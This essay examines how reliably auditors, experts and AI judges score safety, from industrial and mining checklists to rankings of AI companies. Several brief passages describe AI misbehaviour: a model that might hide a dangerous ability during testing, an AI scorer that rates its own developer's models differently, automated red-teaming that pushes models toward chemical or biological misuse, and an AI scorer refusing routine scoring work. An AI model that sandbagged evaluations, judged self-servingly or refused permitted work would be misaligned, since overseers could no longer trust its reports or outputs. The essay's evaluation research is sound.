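A later study had much better results and did correct for chance. LaMontagne, Stoddard and colleagues (2009), in *A hazardous substance exposure prevention rating method for intervention needs assessment*, tested a checklist for judging how well small factories protect workers from dangerous substances. Two industrial hygienists, specialists in workplace health hazards, walked through the same 36 production areas on the same day without discussing their assessments. They answered yes/no questions, and a fixed rule turned the answers into a score from 1 to 6. The scores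 matched in 78% of the areas, and weighted kappa was 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.93).

LaMontagne and colleagues warn that this may be an overestimate, because both hygienists had helped to develop the method. But Dyjack's auditors had also helped to develop their own method, and their kappa was 0.28 at best. The difference in agreement more likely comes from what each group had to judge. The hygienists looked for things that were visible on the day, such as whether a process used open tanks or had local ventilation. LaMontagne and colleagues left out of the score items that a walk-through could not reliably settle, such as whether the company monitored exposure. Dyjack's auditors had to rate matters such as communication and employee participation, which they could not see by inspecting equipment.

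Some of the extra agreement probably also came from the scoring rule, which ignored some differences in the answers. A process counted as high-risk if it had even one major warning sign, so two hygienists who disagreed about several minor signs could still give it the same rating. Ignoring those differences is reasonable for a checklist about chemicals, but it would be a poor choice for an audit whose main purpose is to judge management.

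The results so far say something about each of the usual remedies:

Training is probably necessary for assessors to agree, but it is clearly not sufficient. Kuusisto's students agreed with him more than the untrained company staff did, while Dyjack's highly trained auditors did worse than the students. *Improving Inter Assessor Reliability for Health Service Accreditation* (2014), an Australian literature review, recommends choosing experienced assessors and training them in the criteria, but adds that these strategies still need testing in health care accreditation. A useful course would have trainees score the same site separately and then argue about the items they scored differently.

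Kuusisto knew the checklist but was not very familiar with American safety law, while the company staff knew their factories but were new to the checklist. It therefore seems sensible to pair an outside auditor with somebody who knows the site, as long as they both write down their scores before comparing them.

**Time on site.** More time should help when assessors saw different evidence, as at the 3,000-employee factory, but it won't help much if they saw the same evidence and disagree about what is good enough. The students agreed fairly well with Kuusisto after a three-hour interview, while Dyjack's auditors did not agree with each other after a day. Researchers have not tested the effect of time by sending auditors to the same sites for visits of different lengths.

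**Anchors.** In the final test of MISHA, three assessors gave the company's follow-up of accidents and illness 50%, 61% and 72%, while two others gave it 11%. Kuusisto concluded that they had different ideas of an acceptable level. MISHA used the same four general descriptions as anchors for every activity, and assessors had to decide for themselves what counted as notable in phrases such as "no notable deficiencies". But detailed anchors don't guarantee agreement. The Diekemper and Spartz checklist had criteria for every level of every activity, and agreement was still poor when it was used in America. Detailed anchors can also produce agreement because they are easy to meet. Kuusisto thought scores for controlling industrial hazards were so uniform partly because almost any modern factory could meet the criteria.

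### How much a team helps

Another remedy is to average the scores of several assessors, since some of their errors will cancel out. If r is the reliability of one assessor, as measured by the ICC, then the reliability of the average of k assessors is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one assessor's reliability is 0.60, two assessors together would reach 0.75. If it is 0.20, near the middle of Dyjack's results, it would take ten assessors to get above 0.70. A second auditor is therefore worth adding when the checklist is already fairly reliable, but an unreliable checklist needs rewriting.

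The formula assumes that assessors make their errors independently. When six students scored protective equipment 2 and Kuusisto scored it 4, the formula would not have helped, because more students from the same course would probably also have scored it 2. Assessors with different backgrounds will agree less often, but their average score is less likely to reflect a shared mistake.

### The same audit repeated over time

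An assessor might also disagree with their own earlier judgement. In 2005, Bigelow and Robson found no study that repeated a safety audit after a short interval to see whether it gave the same result. This is surprising, because companies often use audits to track their progress from year to year.

In a later study of clinical records, Injeyan and colleagues' three auditors reviewed the same patient files twice, three weeks apart. Kappa between their own first and second answers was 0.75 for the objective items and 0.63 for the subjective ones, both higher than between different auditors. On the subjective items, one auditor had a kappa of 0.76 and another only 0.49. A site visit would probably be less repeatable, since a patient file stays the same, while a second visit to a factory means different shifts, different interviews and staff who now know the questions.

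Bigelow and Robson think low agreement matters little when a company only wants a first diagnosis of its problems. A missed weakness may turn up later, and a false alarm wastes some time. Low agreement matters much more when certification depends on the score, or when different auditors score the company in different years.

The hospital's total of 66.75 shows how large the second problem can be. Suppose different auditors' totals for the same hospital have a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two auditors' totals then has a standard deviation of about 7, so a change of up to 14 points from one year to the next could easily come from the change of auditor. The hospital's score could rise from 66.75 to 78 without any improvement, or fall despite considerable improvement. If the hospital has to change auditors, it could have the old and new ones score it separately in the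 same year and use the gap between their totals to judge later scores.

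## Whether experts agree when they score AI

In the few studies that measured agreement among experts scoring AI, the experts sometimes agreed very closely and sometimes hardly at all. Much seems to depend on what they had to judge. Experts have had only a few years to work out what counts as good in AI, and auditors in the industrial studies still disagreed even though people have inspected factories for well over a century.

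### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether specialists agree about AI advice on mental health. The researchers wrote prompts in which an imaginary user describes a problem such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or compulsive behaviour, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four AI models answered 90 prompts each, for a total of 360 responses.

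Three certified psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Two factors were the severity and likelihood of harm. The other six were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical next steps, and boundaries, meaning how clearly the response stated the limits of an AI. Detailed anchors and training are two of the usual ways to reduce disagreement. The psychiatrists had a detailed anchor for every score, and before scoring they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and some practice ratings.

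Agreement was still poor. On all eight factors, the ICC for a single expert was below 0.40, a common minimum for acceptable reliability. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. With all factors pooled, it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the responses.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different outlooks. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that could not. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might end the conversation. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI cannot see, and gave the lowest scores overall.

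These outlooks help explain the result for boundaries. Expert C gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A, who required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy, gave an average score of 3.8. Both standards are defensible, and neither expert had misread the responses.

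Jafari and colleagues go further and say that when one expert gave a high score for boundaries, the others gave low ones. They infer this from a negative Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. But alpha can be negative just because some experts are consistently stricter than others. The small positive ICC suggests that the experts' scores had a slight tendency to rise and fall together.

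Experts also disagreed somewhat more where a mistake would be most dangerous. Their scores differed from their shared mean by an average of 0.60 points on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, and by 0.46 points on responses about ADHD. The difference between the suicide and ADHD responses is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues think it reflects different tolerances for risk and different views on how firmly an AI should direct a user in crisis.

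The study used only three experts, and the researchers picked them for their different backgrounds, so a panel from one clinic would probably have agreed more. Because only one expert represents each outlook, the study can't show whether differences in scores come from the experts' outlooks or their personal habits. No expert scored the same response twice, so the amount of random error is unknown. The researchers first say that 5 is the best score on every factor but later say that higher harm scores mean more harm, so readers can't tell whether expert C found the responses the most dangerous or the least.

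The experts' scores on the eight factors probably also reflect fewer than eight separate judgements. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests the experts recorded one overall impression of risk twice.

### Experts who agreed more

Experts agreed much more closely in *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring how far AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Three specialists in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 conversations for how well the model resisted an automated attacker that kept pressing it for dangerous help. They also scored 50 other responses for how usable the dangerous content was. The ICC for a single expert was 0.91 for the conversations and 0.85 for the responses.

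One of the three was consistently stricter, with an average score of 51 out of 100, compared with 62 and 63 for the others. As a share of the scale, that gap is about as large as the overall gap between the strictest and most lenient psychiatrists. It lowered the ICC only slightly because the conversations differed so much, from firm refusals to detailed instructions, whereas the responses the psychiatrists scored were probably more alike.

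The subject must also have helped the experts agree, because whether a set of instructions would work is mostly a question of chemistry or biology, while how much a chatbot should say about its own limits depends partly on values.

Legal compliance seems to fall in between. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) contains 120 fictional technical documents, each describing an AI system that might or might not comply with one article of the EU's AI Act. Three raters from a group of six law students, graduates and lawyers scored each document from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65, just under the 0.67 that researchers often treat as a minimum. One credit-scoring system received a 1 and two 5s.

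Much of this disagreement came from two assessors, one who tended to score low and one who tended to score high. Without their scores, alpha would have been 0.79. But Marino and colleagues rightly kept them, because courts had not yet interpreted the Act and nobody could show that either assessor was wrong.

### What averaging can fix

The formula for the reliability of several assessors' average, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, can also be turned around. If one assessor's reliability is r, the number of assessors k needed to reach a target reliability R is:

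k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

For a target of 0.70 and the psychiatrists' pooled reliability of 0.269, k is (0.70 × 0.731) / (0.269 × 0.30), or 6.3, so the panel would need seven experts. Here is the same calculation for each factor:

| Factor | ICC, one expert | ICC, average of three | Experts needed for 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 25 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 13 |
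| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 11 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 10 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 10 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 7 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 7 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 6 |

Scoring boundaries alone would take 25 psychiatrists and 9,000 scores, more than the whole study collected.

Averaging scores from a larger panel mostly removes random errors, such as those of an expert who misses a sentence or hesitates between a 3 and a 4.

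Averaging does not cancel disagreement over what counts as safe in the same way. Suppose 60% of psychiatrists share expert C's standard and would give a response a 2 for boundaries, while 40% share expert A's and would give it a 4. Large panels would average close to 2.8. That average is repeatable, as the formula predicts, but it mainly reflects how many psychiatrists hold each standard. If the proportions were reversed, the same response would get 3.2. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice. It may be a fair one, as long as readers know that the score works like a vote.

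Averaging can also produce a finding that no auditor reached. Suppose one auditor at the hospital thinks doctors must check every draft against the patient's record, and scores clinician review at 25. Another thinks a quick look is enough for routine cases, and scores it at 75. The average is 50, which on the hospital's anchors means that doctors check properly on only some wards. Neither auditor found that, but the hospital would just meet the floor of 50 for clinician review.

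Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because one expert would have to give up a defensible standard, and long discussions can produce conformity instead of better judgement. For some items, though, the designer can separate facts from values. The boundaries item could become two yes/no questions: whether the AI identifies itself as an AI, and whether it suggests professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both answers. The designer would then have to decide openly how much each answer counts.

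This is harder for something like empathy, where Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their outlook before they start and that researchers keep each expert's scores separate. They also suggest treating wide disagreement as a reason for more caution or human review. That seems sensible for an audit, since a board should know if one of its three experts thinks a deployment is dangerous.

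### What the public rankings leave out

Readers of most public rankings of AI companies can't tell how much the scorers agreed. An exception is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores AI developers on how much they disclose. Two researchers independently decide whether a company earns the point for each of 100 indicators, and they count their disagreements before discussing them.

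*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reports that two researchers agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 scoring decisions, with a kappa of 0.67. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. The agreement rate was 85.3% across 1,400 decisions in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and 89.4% across 1,300 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. On average, the researchers initially disagreed on about 15 of each company's 100 points in 2023 and about 11 in 2025.

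Clearer wording may explain the improvement. The 2025 edition kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter and more specific. For example, companies used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, and now have to list the capabilities they specifically trained for. But so much changed that nobody can be sure the wording was the cause. The researchers also have an easier task than judging safety, because they only decide whether a company has disclosed something. And they scored the same collected information, so their agreement doesn't show whether the search missed anything.

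Readers of the AI Safety Index cannot check how closely its reviewers agreed, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential and its account of the grading gives no figure for agreement. A C+ could mean that every reviewer gave a C+, or that half gave a B+ and half a D+. A reviewer who is equally strict with every company would not change the ranking, but reviewers with different priorities might rank the companies differently. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's lead of 0.27 points over Google DeepMind is larger than that disagreement. The institute could publish the range of grades, or an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), without revealing who gave which grade.

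Stelling and colleagues revised SaferAI's scores until disagreements were minimal, but they didn't first score the same criteria independently, so we can't tell how much their separate scores would have differed. This matters most when scores are close, as with Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. A difference of one 25-point step on about three criteria of average weight would reverse their order. Another ranking, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the rankings measuring different things, which is plausible, but some of it could also come from the scorers.

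Outsiders could check whether other scorers agree with SaferAI, because the frameworks and scoring criteria are public. Another team could score a random 100 of the 780 company-criterion pairs without looking at SaferAI's scores, and then compare the results.

### AI models as scorers

Because expert time is expensive, researchers are increasingly asking AI models to apply the scoring rules. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that assessing one system under the EU's AI Act can take two and a half days and cost €7,500.

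In FUSE, an AI scorer ranked the items much as the experts' average did, with rank correlations of 0.78 for the conversations and 0.63 for the responses. But on a 100-point scale, its scores were higher than the experts' by 23.8 points for the conversations and 18.4 points for the responses. It was therefore too generous on the conversations, where a higher score means that the model resisted better, and too severe on the responses, where a higher score means more usable dangerous content.

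Subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct this, because the gap was 17 points for conversations that the AI scorer rated safe and 40 points for those it rated unsafe. Jin and colleagues therefore use its scores only to rank models. But the scorer, GPT-4o-mini, rated content from other GPT models 7.9 points more harmful than five other AI scorers did on average, while the difference for other companies' models was 1.4 to 2.6 points. This bias could easily change the ranking, since all twelve models' scores for harmful content lie within 8.6 points of each other.

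GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models can do much better on well-defined tasks. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how well AI agents investigate and repair a computer network after a break-in. Three recent models from different developers scored the agents' work at a series of checkpoints. A security expert scored 60 of the checkpoints without seeing the models' results, and weighted kappa between the expert and the models was 0.94. The models were slightly stricter than the expert. This agreement is excellent, but the comparison used only one expert.

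Marino and colleagues also had ten AI models score their legal documents. The models' agreement with the median expert, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.62 to 0.86. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 documents. The weakest, o3 mini, was more generous than the experts on 54% of the documents and stricter on 2%. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less generous than before but lowered its agreement with the experts. Real documents may be harder to score, because an AI model wrote these from instructions that specified the violations.

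Two other studies found that AI scorers agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) found this for evidence relevant to the EU's code of practice for AI developers, although one of its two AI scorers refused to score 12 of the sampled responses. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found it for 80 examples scored on twenty safety principles. But human agreement is a useful benchmark only if it is high, and the psychiatrists' agreement on boundaries was very low.

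AI scorers seem to have more trouble with the kinds of item that divide people. For *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote separate scoring rules for 450 questions about online privacy and security. An AI scorer's results correlated with the specialists' at 0.96 on factual points and 0.78 on tone and delivery. The researchers had adjusted the scorer's instructions to match those specialists' scores, so it might do somewhat worse on new questions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found AI scorers better at recognising explicit harms, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

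The study closest to scoring safety frameworks, *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), is less encouraging. An AI model and three people scored how closely AI safety documents matched on activities such as testing and training staff. The people mostly agreed with each other, but the model's scores differed from theirs by an average of one to two points on a five-point scale. The paper recommends using the model to draft comparisons for people to review.

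*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that AI scorers were stricter than experts about whether a piece of work met a criterion, so an auditor can't assume they are always too generous. The auditor has to measure the size and direction of the error by comparing AI scorers with experts on the task in question.

### Consistent scoring and agreement with experts

An AI scorer can give the same answer every time and still disagree with experts, so consistency alone does not show that it is more reliable than an expert panel. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that AI scorers with very repeatable verdicts often had a severe bias towards answers in a particular position, such as first. It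 also found that good performance on one set of tests did not reliably carry over to another, with some models moving as many as 14 places in the rankings.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately measured two abilities a good scorer should have: keeping its verdict when an edit changes only irrelevant things, such as the format, and changing its verdict when a small edit alters the quality being judged. AI scorers that did well on the first test, with an average of 0.945, scored only 0.319 on the second. Such a scorer might give the hospital's incident procedure a 75 whatever its format, and still give it a 75 after somebody deletes the line that says who must act on each report.

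Even agreement with people can be misleading. Chen and colleagues found that a method that used only surface features reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67% of the human votes in one. An AI scorer could therefore agree with people fairly often by preferring, say, longer answers.

An auditor who wants an AI model to score thousands of the hospital's records should first have two experts independently score a random sample. If the experts disagree, the scoring rules need revising before the model can help. If they agree, the auditor can compare the model's scores with theirs on each item, using both the average gap in points and the correlation. The auditor should also alter a few records in ways that ought to change the score, such as removing a doctor's correction, and check whether the model's score changes.

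The experts should write the criteria themselves. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models chose the better of two answers in 1,147 difficult cases. The models were about 27 percentage points less accurate with their own criteria than with criteria written by people.

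## Whether a high score means a safer system

Even if several careful assessors give a hospital almost the same total, its board still needs to know whether a hospital that scores 80 harms fewer patients than one that scores 60. Researchers have compared a few industrial checklists with accident records, mostly with weak results. The link between scores and safety is still an assumption for the rankings of AI companies.

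### Three kinds of validity

A checklist has content validity if its items cover everything they should. The mining version of Frank Bird's rating system had almost 1,000 questions, but H. S. Eisner and J. P. Leger, who studied it in South Africa, found that it covered minor hazards in detail and missed major ones. The American Industrial Hygiene Association's checklist does much better, according to Bigelow and Robson. Its designers reviewed 13 published standards, chose four that together covered the content of all 13, and reworked their clauses into 486 criteria. But Dyjack's two expert auditors barely agreed when they used this checklist, so a thorough list can still produce unreliable scores.

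Construct validity means that scores behave as a theory of safety predicts. For example, a factory's score should rise when it improves its safety management. In a 2004 study, seven factories ran a programme on workplace safety and healthy living, and eight ran one on healthy living alone. Scores on all four sections of the checklist rose more at the factories with the safety programme, but the difference was statistically significant for only one section. The comparison matters because people who run a programme may expect to see improvement. Another company's scores rose from 63% to 79% in two years, but its own auditors did the scoring.

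A score has criterion validity if it tracks an accepted measure of what it is meant to assess. For a mine, that measure could be deaths, and for the hospital it could be wrong doses that reach patients. Criterion validity is what a board or a regulator most wants from a score. Some researchers treat it as a form of construct validity, because accident records are also imperfect measures of safety.

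### The limit set by reliability

An unreliable score can't have high criterion validity. A score reflects partly the true state of the site and partly the assessor's error. If r is the score's reliability and the errors are random, then:

correlation of score with outcome = correlation of true state with outcome × √r

No correlation can exceed 1, so the score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed √r, the square root of its reliability. For one psychiatrist scoring AI advice, r was 0.27, which makes the limit 0.52. Even if the true quality of the advice predicted harm perfectly, one psychiatrist's scores could account for only 27% of the variation in harm (0.52 squared). Averaging three psychiatrists' scores would raise the reliability to about 0.53 and the limit to 0.73.

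Outcome measures also contain errors, which lower the limit further. If q is the reliability of the outcome measure, the limit is √(rq). With a reliability of 0.27 for the score and 0.5 for a hospital's count of harmful errors, the limit would be 0.37.

The formula gives only a maximum, and it assumes that the assessor's errors are unrelated to the outcome. An auditor who has read about a fatal accident at a mine may give the whole site lower scores. The scores might then correlate with past deaths better than the formula allows, but they would only reflect what the auditor had already read.

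### Star ratings in South African mines

Eisner and Leger compared the stars that mines had earned under Bird's system with their rates of death and injury. Bigelow and Robson report these correlations, from 33 work sites:

| Outcome | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Reportable injury rate | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The correlations between a mine's stars and its deaths were negative but weak, those with injuries were about zero, and none of the four was statistically significant. If more stars meant a safer mine, all four would be clearly negative.

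The stars may still have been useful. With 33 sites, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.34 to be statistically significant, and Bigelow and Robson suspect that each year's figures cover only about half of the sites. Even if they cover all 33, the 1986 correlation with deaths is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.53 to 0.12, so the stars could have been a fairly good guide to deaths or no guide at all.

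The ratings also hardly varied. In 1986, 58% of the mines had five stars, the maximum, and another 27% had four. A rating can't separate safe mines from dangerous ones if most get four or five stars, and several five-star mines regularly had multiple deaths a year. Five stars required at least 90% on every element, which Eisner and Leger considered close to perfection for a mine, so they suspected, but could not prove, that the auditing was biased.

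The injury rates may have been unreliable too. Eisner and Leger (1988), in *Safety in South African mines*, found that reported injuries had fallen rapidly over a decade in which death rates stayed the same. They saw no evidence that the mines had become safer, and thought it more likely that injuries were being under-reported and that the star ratings had encouraged this. If so, the rating scheme had distorted one of the measures that could have been used to test it.

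A later South African study, *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety management system* (Hedlund, 2014), was more favourable. It examined companies that used a similar scheme, run by the National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA), between 1997 and 1999. These companies seemed to have fewer fatal and permanently disabling injuries than manufacturing in general, and those with more stars had fewer of these injuries. Hedlund calls the stars a "sound although imperfect predictor" of injury rates.

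Some of that relationship comes from how the stars were awarded, though. To earn five stars, a company needed at least 91% on the audit and no more than one disabling injury per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. A company with many injuries therefore could not earn five stars, however good its audit. A fairer test would compare the audit percentage alone with later injuries. The audits were also voluntary, and Hedlund suspects that some unsafe companies dropped out after a run of injuries and that others deceived the auditors.

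A South African commission of inquiry looked at safety rating schemes for mines in 1995. It found no basis for encouraging mines to adopt them, partly because very large disasters kept happening at mines with high ratings.

### Three smaller tests

The Diekemper and Spartz checklist did somewhat better in a 1989 Finnish study. The researchers scored eleven companies in two industries, some with low accident rates and some with high. They compared the two groups' average scores on each of the checklist's five sections within each industry, and the low-accident companies scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, they would score higher in seven or more about 17% of the time. Two sections, on controlling hazards and on investigating accidents, clearly separated the safer companies from the others. But with so few companies, two of the five sections could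 easily do this by chance, and the researchers did no statistical tests.

The test of MANAGER, an audit for chemical plants, had a better design but only two sites. For *A Comparative Study of the Management Effectiveness of Two Technically Similar Major Hazard Sites*, Williams and Hurst (1992) chose two companies that stored chlorine in practically identical plants and scored both before seeing any accident data. On MANAGER's scale, 1 is average and higher is worse. Company A scored 0.9 and company B 1.7, so the researchers predicted that B's risk would be about twice A's.

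The companies then handed over their injury rates, and B's was indeed higher. Williams and Hurst describe A as about twice as safe, but in their table B's rate is only about 1.4 times A's in each of the three periods. More importantly, even a worthless score would put two companies in the right order half the time. The injury rates also covered each whole company, because the sites had only five or six staff during the day. At those rates, a site that small would have a reportable injury about once in 20 years. And most workplace injuries have little to do with chlorine escaping, the accident MANAGER is meant to predict.

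PRIMA, a later audit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive helped develop, covers eight areas, such as routine inspection and the supervision of maintenance. *Measures of Safety Management Performance and Attitudes to Safety at Major Hazard Sites* (Hurst and colleagues, 1996) compared PRIMA scores with accident data at six sites in four European countries. Bigelow and Robson report that the scores had no apparent relation to leaks of dangerous substances or to injuries that led to lost working time. The scores did correlate strongly with the accidents that workers reported in a questionnaire.

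Hurst and colleagues considered the questionnaire the most reliable measure because definitions of the other two varied between companies. That defence is reasonable, but such an audit most needs to predict leaks. Bigelow and Robson call the results generally very positive, which seems too generous when only one of three measures showed a relationship. Six sites are also too few for firm conclusions. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a strong relationship with leaks.

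### Why rare disasters make the test hard

Major accidents are rare, even at dangerous sites. A badly run plant may go 30 years without an explosion, so a clean record is weak evidence that a plant is well run.

Suppose low-scoring plants have one disaster per 1,000 years of operation and high-scoring plants have half as many. Researchers would need to observe about 70 disasters to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With equal numbers of both kinds of plant, that would take about 90,000 plant-years, such as 3,000 plants for 30 years, during which the plants, the staff and the checklist would all change.

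Researchers therefore use more common events. Cuts and falls are frequent but often have different causes from explosions. Warning signs that precede a disaster are more promising. For example, the gauge at Buncefield stuck 14 times in the months before the fire. A study that compared audit scores with stuck gauges and small leaks could have enough events to analyse within a few years, though researchers would still have to show that these warning signs lead to disasters.

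### From good documents to low risk

For AI companies, the argument that a high score means low risk needs even more steps, because the scorers mostly read documents. Stelling and colleagues say openly that they are assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The company does what its framework describes.
2. What the framework describes reduces risk.
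3. The company wrote its framework to manage risk and not to earn a high score.

If all three are true, a company with a high score should be less dangerous than one with a low score, other things being equal.

For a high score to mean a safer system, the company has to do what its framework describes. xAI did not when it released Grok 4 without the model card that its framework had led people to expect. Stelling and colleagues add that a draft of xAI's framework had set specific limits for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking, and the final framework, published a month after the model's release, left them out. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds.

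One reply is that frameworks are becoming enforceable. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. This should help with clear promises, but what counts as a violation is still uncertain, and a company can't easily violate a promise that it "may consider" something. The law could therefore encourage the vague wording that SaferAI marks down. The Future of Life Institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true, because it can't check them.

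A high score means a safer system only if the measures the framework describes reduce risk. A company can carry out a test as described and learn nothing from it. A reviewer quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* complained that companies usually leave out the reasoning that connects a test to the risk it is supposed to measure.

SaferAI took its criteria from older high-risk industries, which helps, but the South African mines and PRIMA show that little evidence links audit scores to safety even there. Those industries also learned gradually from accidents, while Stelling and colleagues warn that some AI accidents could be irreversible. They add that an advanced model, unlike a storage tank, might hide a dangerous ability during a test. Some practices, such as testing for dangerous abilities, still make obvious sense, because a company that never tests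 for them is unlikely to find them in time. It is much less obvious that a company scoring 34% is safer than one scoring 24%.

**A high score is better evidence of safety if the company did not write its framework to fit the checklist.** SaferAI publishes suggestions for improving every score, so a company could raise its total by copying the recommended sentences. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. The study discloses this, and the advice may well have made G42 safer. But a reader can't tell from the score whether G42 manages risk better than Meta or just had better advice about what to write.

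The AI Safety Index has the same problem on a smaller scale. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey already influences companies' internal discussions. That could mean companies are becoming more careful or just better at answering surveys.

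Writing for the checklist is harmless, and even desirable, when a company can earn the marks only by doing something useful. This is true of items such as "outside testers tried to break the safeguards and published the results", but not of items that a company can satisfy by writing a paragraph.

It also helps to ask people who have less reason to give the approved answer. An analysis of mine audits from the Government of Ontario found that audit results tended to match injury statistics better when auditors put more of their questions to workers. Senior people usually knew the "correct" answers, while workers could see whether anyone followed the policies. For an AI company, the equivalent would be confidential interviews with the engineers who run the safety tests.

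Each weak premise makes the score a weaker indicator of safety. Suppose a score correlates at 0.7 with what companies do, and what they do correlates at 0.7 with how safe their systems are. If nothing else connects the score to safety, the two correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and the score accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in safety.

### Rankings that disagree

If several rankings all measured safety, they should put the companies in roughly the same order. AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, covers what companies do to prevent extreme risks, based on public information. It puts Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta, while SaferAI has Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues cite its score for Google DeepMind as 20%, but an archived page from July 2025 gives 21%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published in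 the same month as SaferAI's study, also has Google DeepMind well ahead:

| Ranking | What it scores | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, December 2025 | Commitments in the framework | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Actions to prevent extreme risks | 21% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Six domains of safety practice | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Six domains of safety practice | 2.01 | 1.32 |
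| Safety frameworks domain only, Summer 2026 | Frameworks, using SaferAI's indicators | C | C- |

Stelling and colleagues reply that the rankings measure different things, and AI Lab Watch's category scores mostly support this. Of its 16-point gap between the two companies, about 7.6 points come from risk assessment (whether companies test their models properly) and another 3.9 come from supporting safety research. A company can do both without writing much about either in its framework.

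But when the institute's panel graded the frameworks themselves with SaferAI's indicators, it still put Google DeepMind slightly ahead. The two companies' scores are so close that small scoring choices can reverse their order. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, at 25% each. If risk treatment, where Google DeepMind is stronger, counted for more than about 32% and the other three shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would finish ahead of Meta. The companies had also updated their frameworks between the two assessments. The different targets therefore explain the large gap in AI Lab Watch, but Meta's one-point lead in SaferAI's ranking is too small to need a separate explanation.

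If SaferAI measures what companies have written and AI Lab Watch measures what they visibly do, neither directly measures how dangerous the companies are. To judge from these scores whether Google DeepMind is safer than Meta, a reader would need to know which of the two measures predicts harm, and nobody has tested that.

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch rank companies similarly. Their rank correlation for the six companies they both scored is about 0.81, and both put Anthropic first. But six companies is a small sample, and rankings that rely on the same public documents can share the same mistakes. The AI Safety Index takes indicators from SaferAI and some of its evidence on safety research from AI Lab Watch, so it isn't an independent check either.

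Stein-Perlman is frank about the limits of the numbers. AI Lab Watch describes its scores and weights as "largely judgment calls", and Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, presents the scorecard mainly as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why it then had so many numbers, Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing. This seems right for a reader who wants to know where to look first. Another commenter asked the harder question of what a score of 37% would mean.

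### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the French AI company that came last in the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, told Axios that the Index penalises open-source efforts. Mistral's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. The company argues that businesses can therefore add the safety controls that suit their situation. It also says it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else, and that open models are a check on those companies' power.

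The objection has some merit. One indicator is whether a company stops customers from disabling a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. The Future of Life Institute also lists concentration of power among the harms that its benchmarks do not capture well. If Mistral is right about that danger, the Index has a gap in its content validity.

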